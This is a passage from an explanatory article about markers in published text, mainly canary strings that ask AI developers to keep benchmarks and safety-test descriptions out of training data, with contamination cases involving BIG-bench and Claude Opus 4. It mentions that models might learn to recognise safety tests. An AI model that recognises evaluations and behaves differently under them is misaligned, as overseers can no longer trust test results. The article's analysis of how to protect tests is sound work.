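The marker would also protect models only from lies, not honest mistakes. The people who ran Anthropic's faulty exercises believed there was no internet access. If they had put that statement between honesty tags, they would have complied with the policy, which forbids only intentional deception, but given the models even more reason to believe something false. Someone would have to check for internet access before tagging a statement that there was none.

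### Canary strings

Some markers are requests to the developers who train models, such as a *canary string*, a long random code that an author puts in a document to ask developers to leave the document out of their training data. The best-known one comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of test questions for language models. A model that has seen the questions may score well from memory. Researchers also use canary strings to keep descriptions of safety tests out of training data, because models might learn to recognise the tests.

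Like robots.txt, a canary string cannot stop anyone who ignores it. But it can leave evidence, because a model that can reproduce the string's random code has almost certainly trained on text that contained it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and it left the benchmark out of its published results. Users later got Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and a basic version of GPT-4 to reproduce BIG-bench's canary code.

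These cases show that three leading developers failed to remove every page with the code. People also quote the code in online discussions, so the cases do not show that all three models were trained on the test questions, or that the developers ignored the code on purpose. A model that fails to reproduce the code may still have been trained on the questions, since a developer could delete the code and keep the questions. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot tell how often they respect these marks.

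Leaving out a canary string can also cause trouble. Anthropic reported in 2025 that an early version of Claude Opus 4 had picked up invented details from one of the company's own safety experiments. Anthropic had published the experiment's transcripts without a canary string, and they ended up in the training data.

Authors can misuse canary strings too. Someone who dislikes AI companies can paste the BIG-bench string into an ordinary blog post. If many people did this, developers who respected the string would lose useful text and might start ignoring it, which would let the real tests into training data. There seems to be no evidence that this has happened. A canary string on an article about a company's honesty policy would also work against that policy, because developers who respected the string would exclude from training the public record that is supposed to earn future models' trust.
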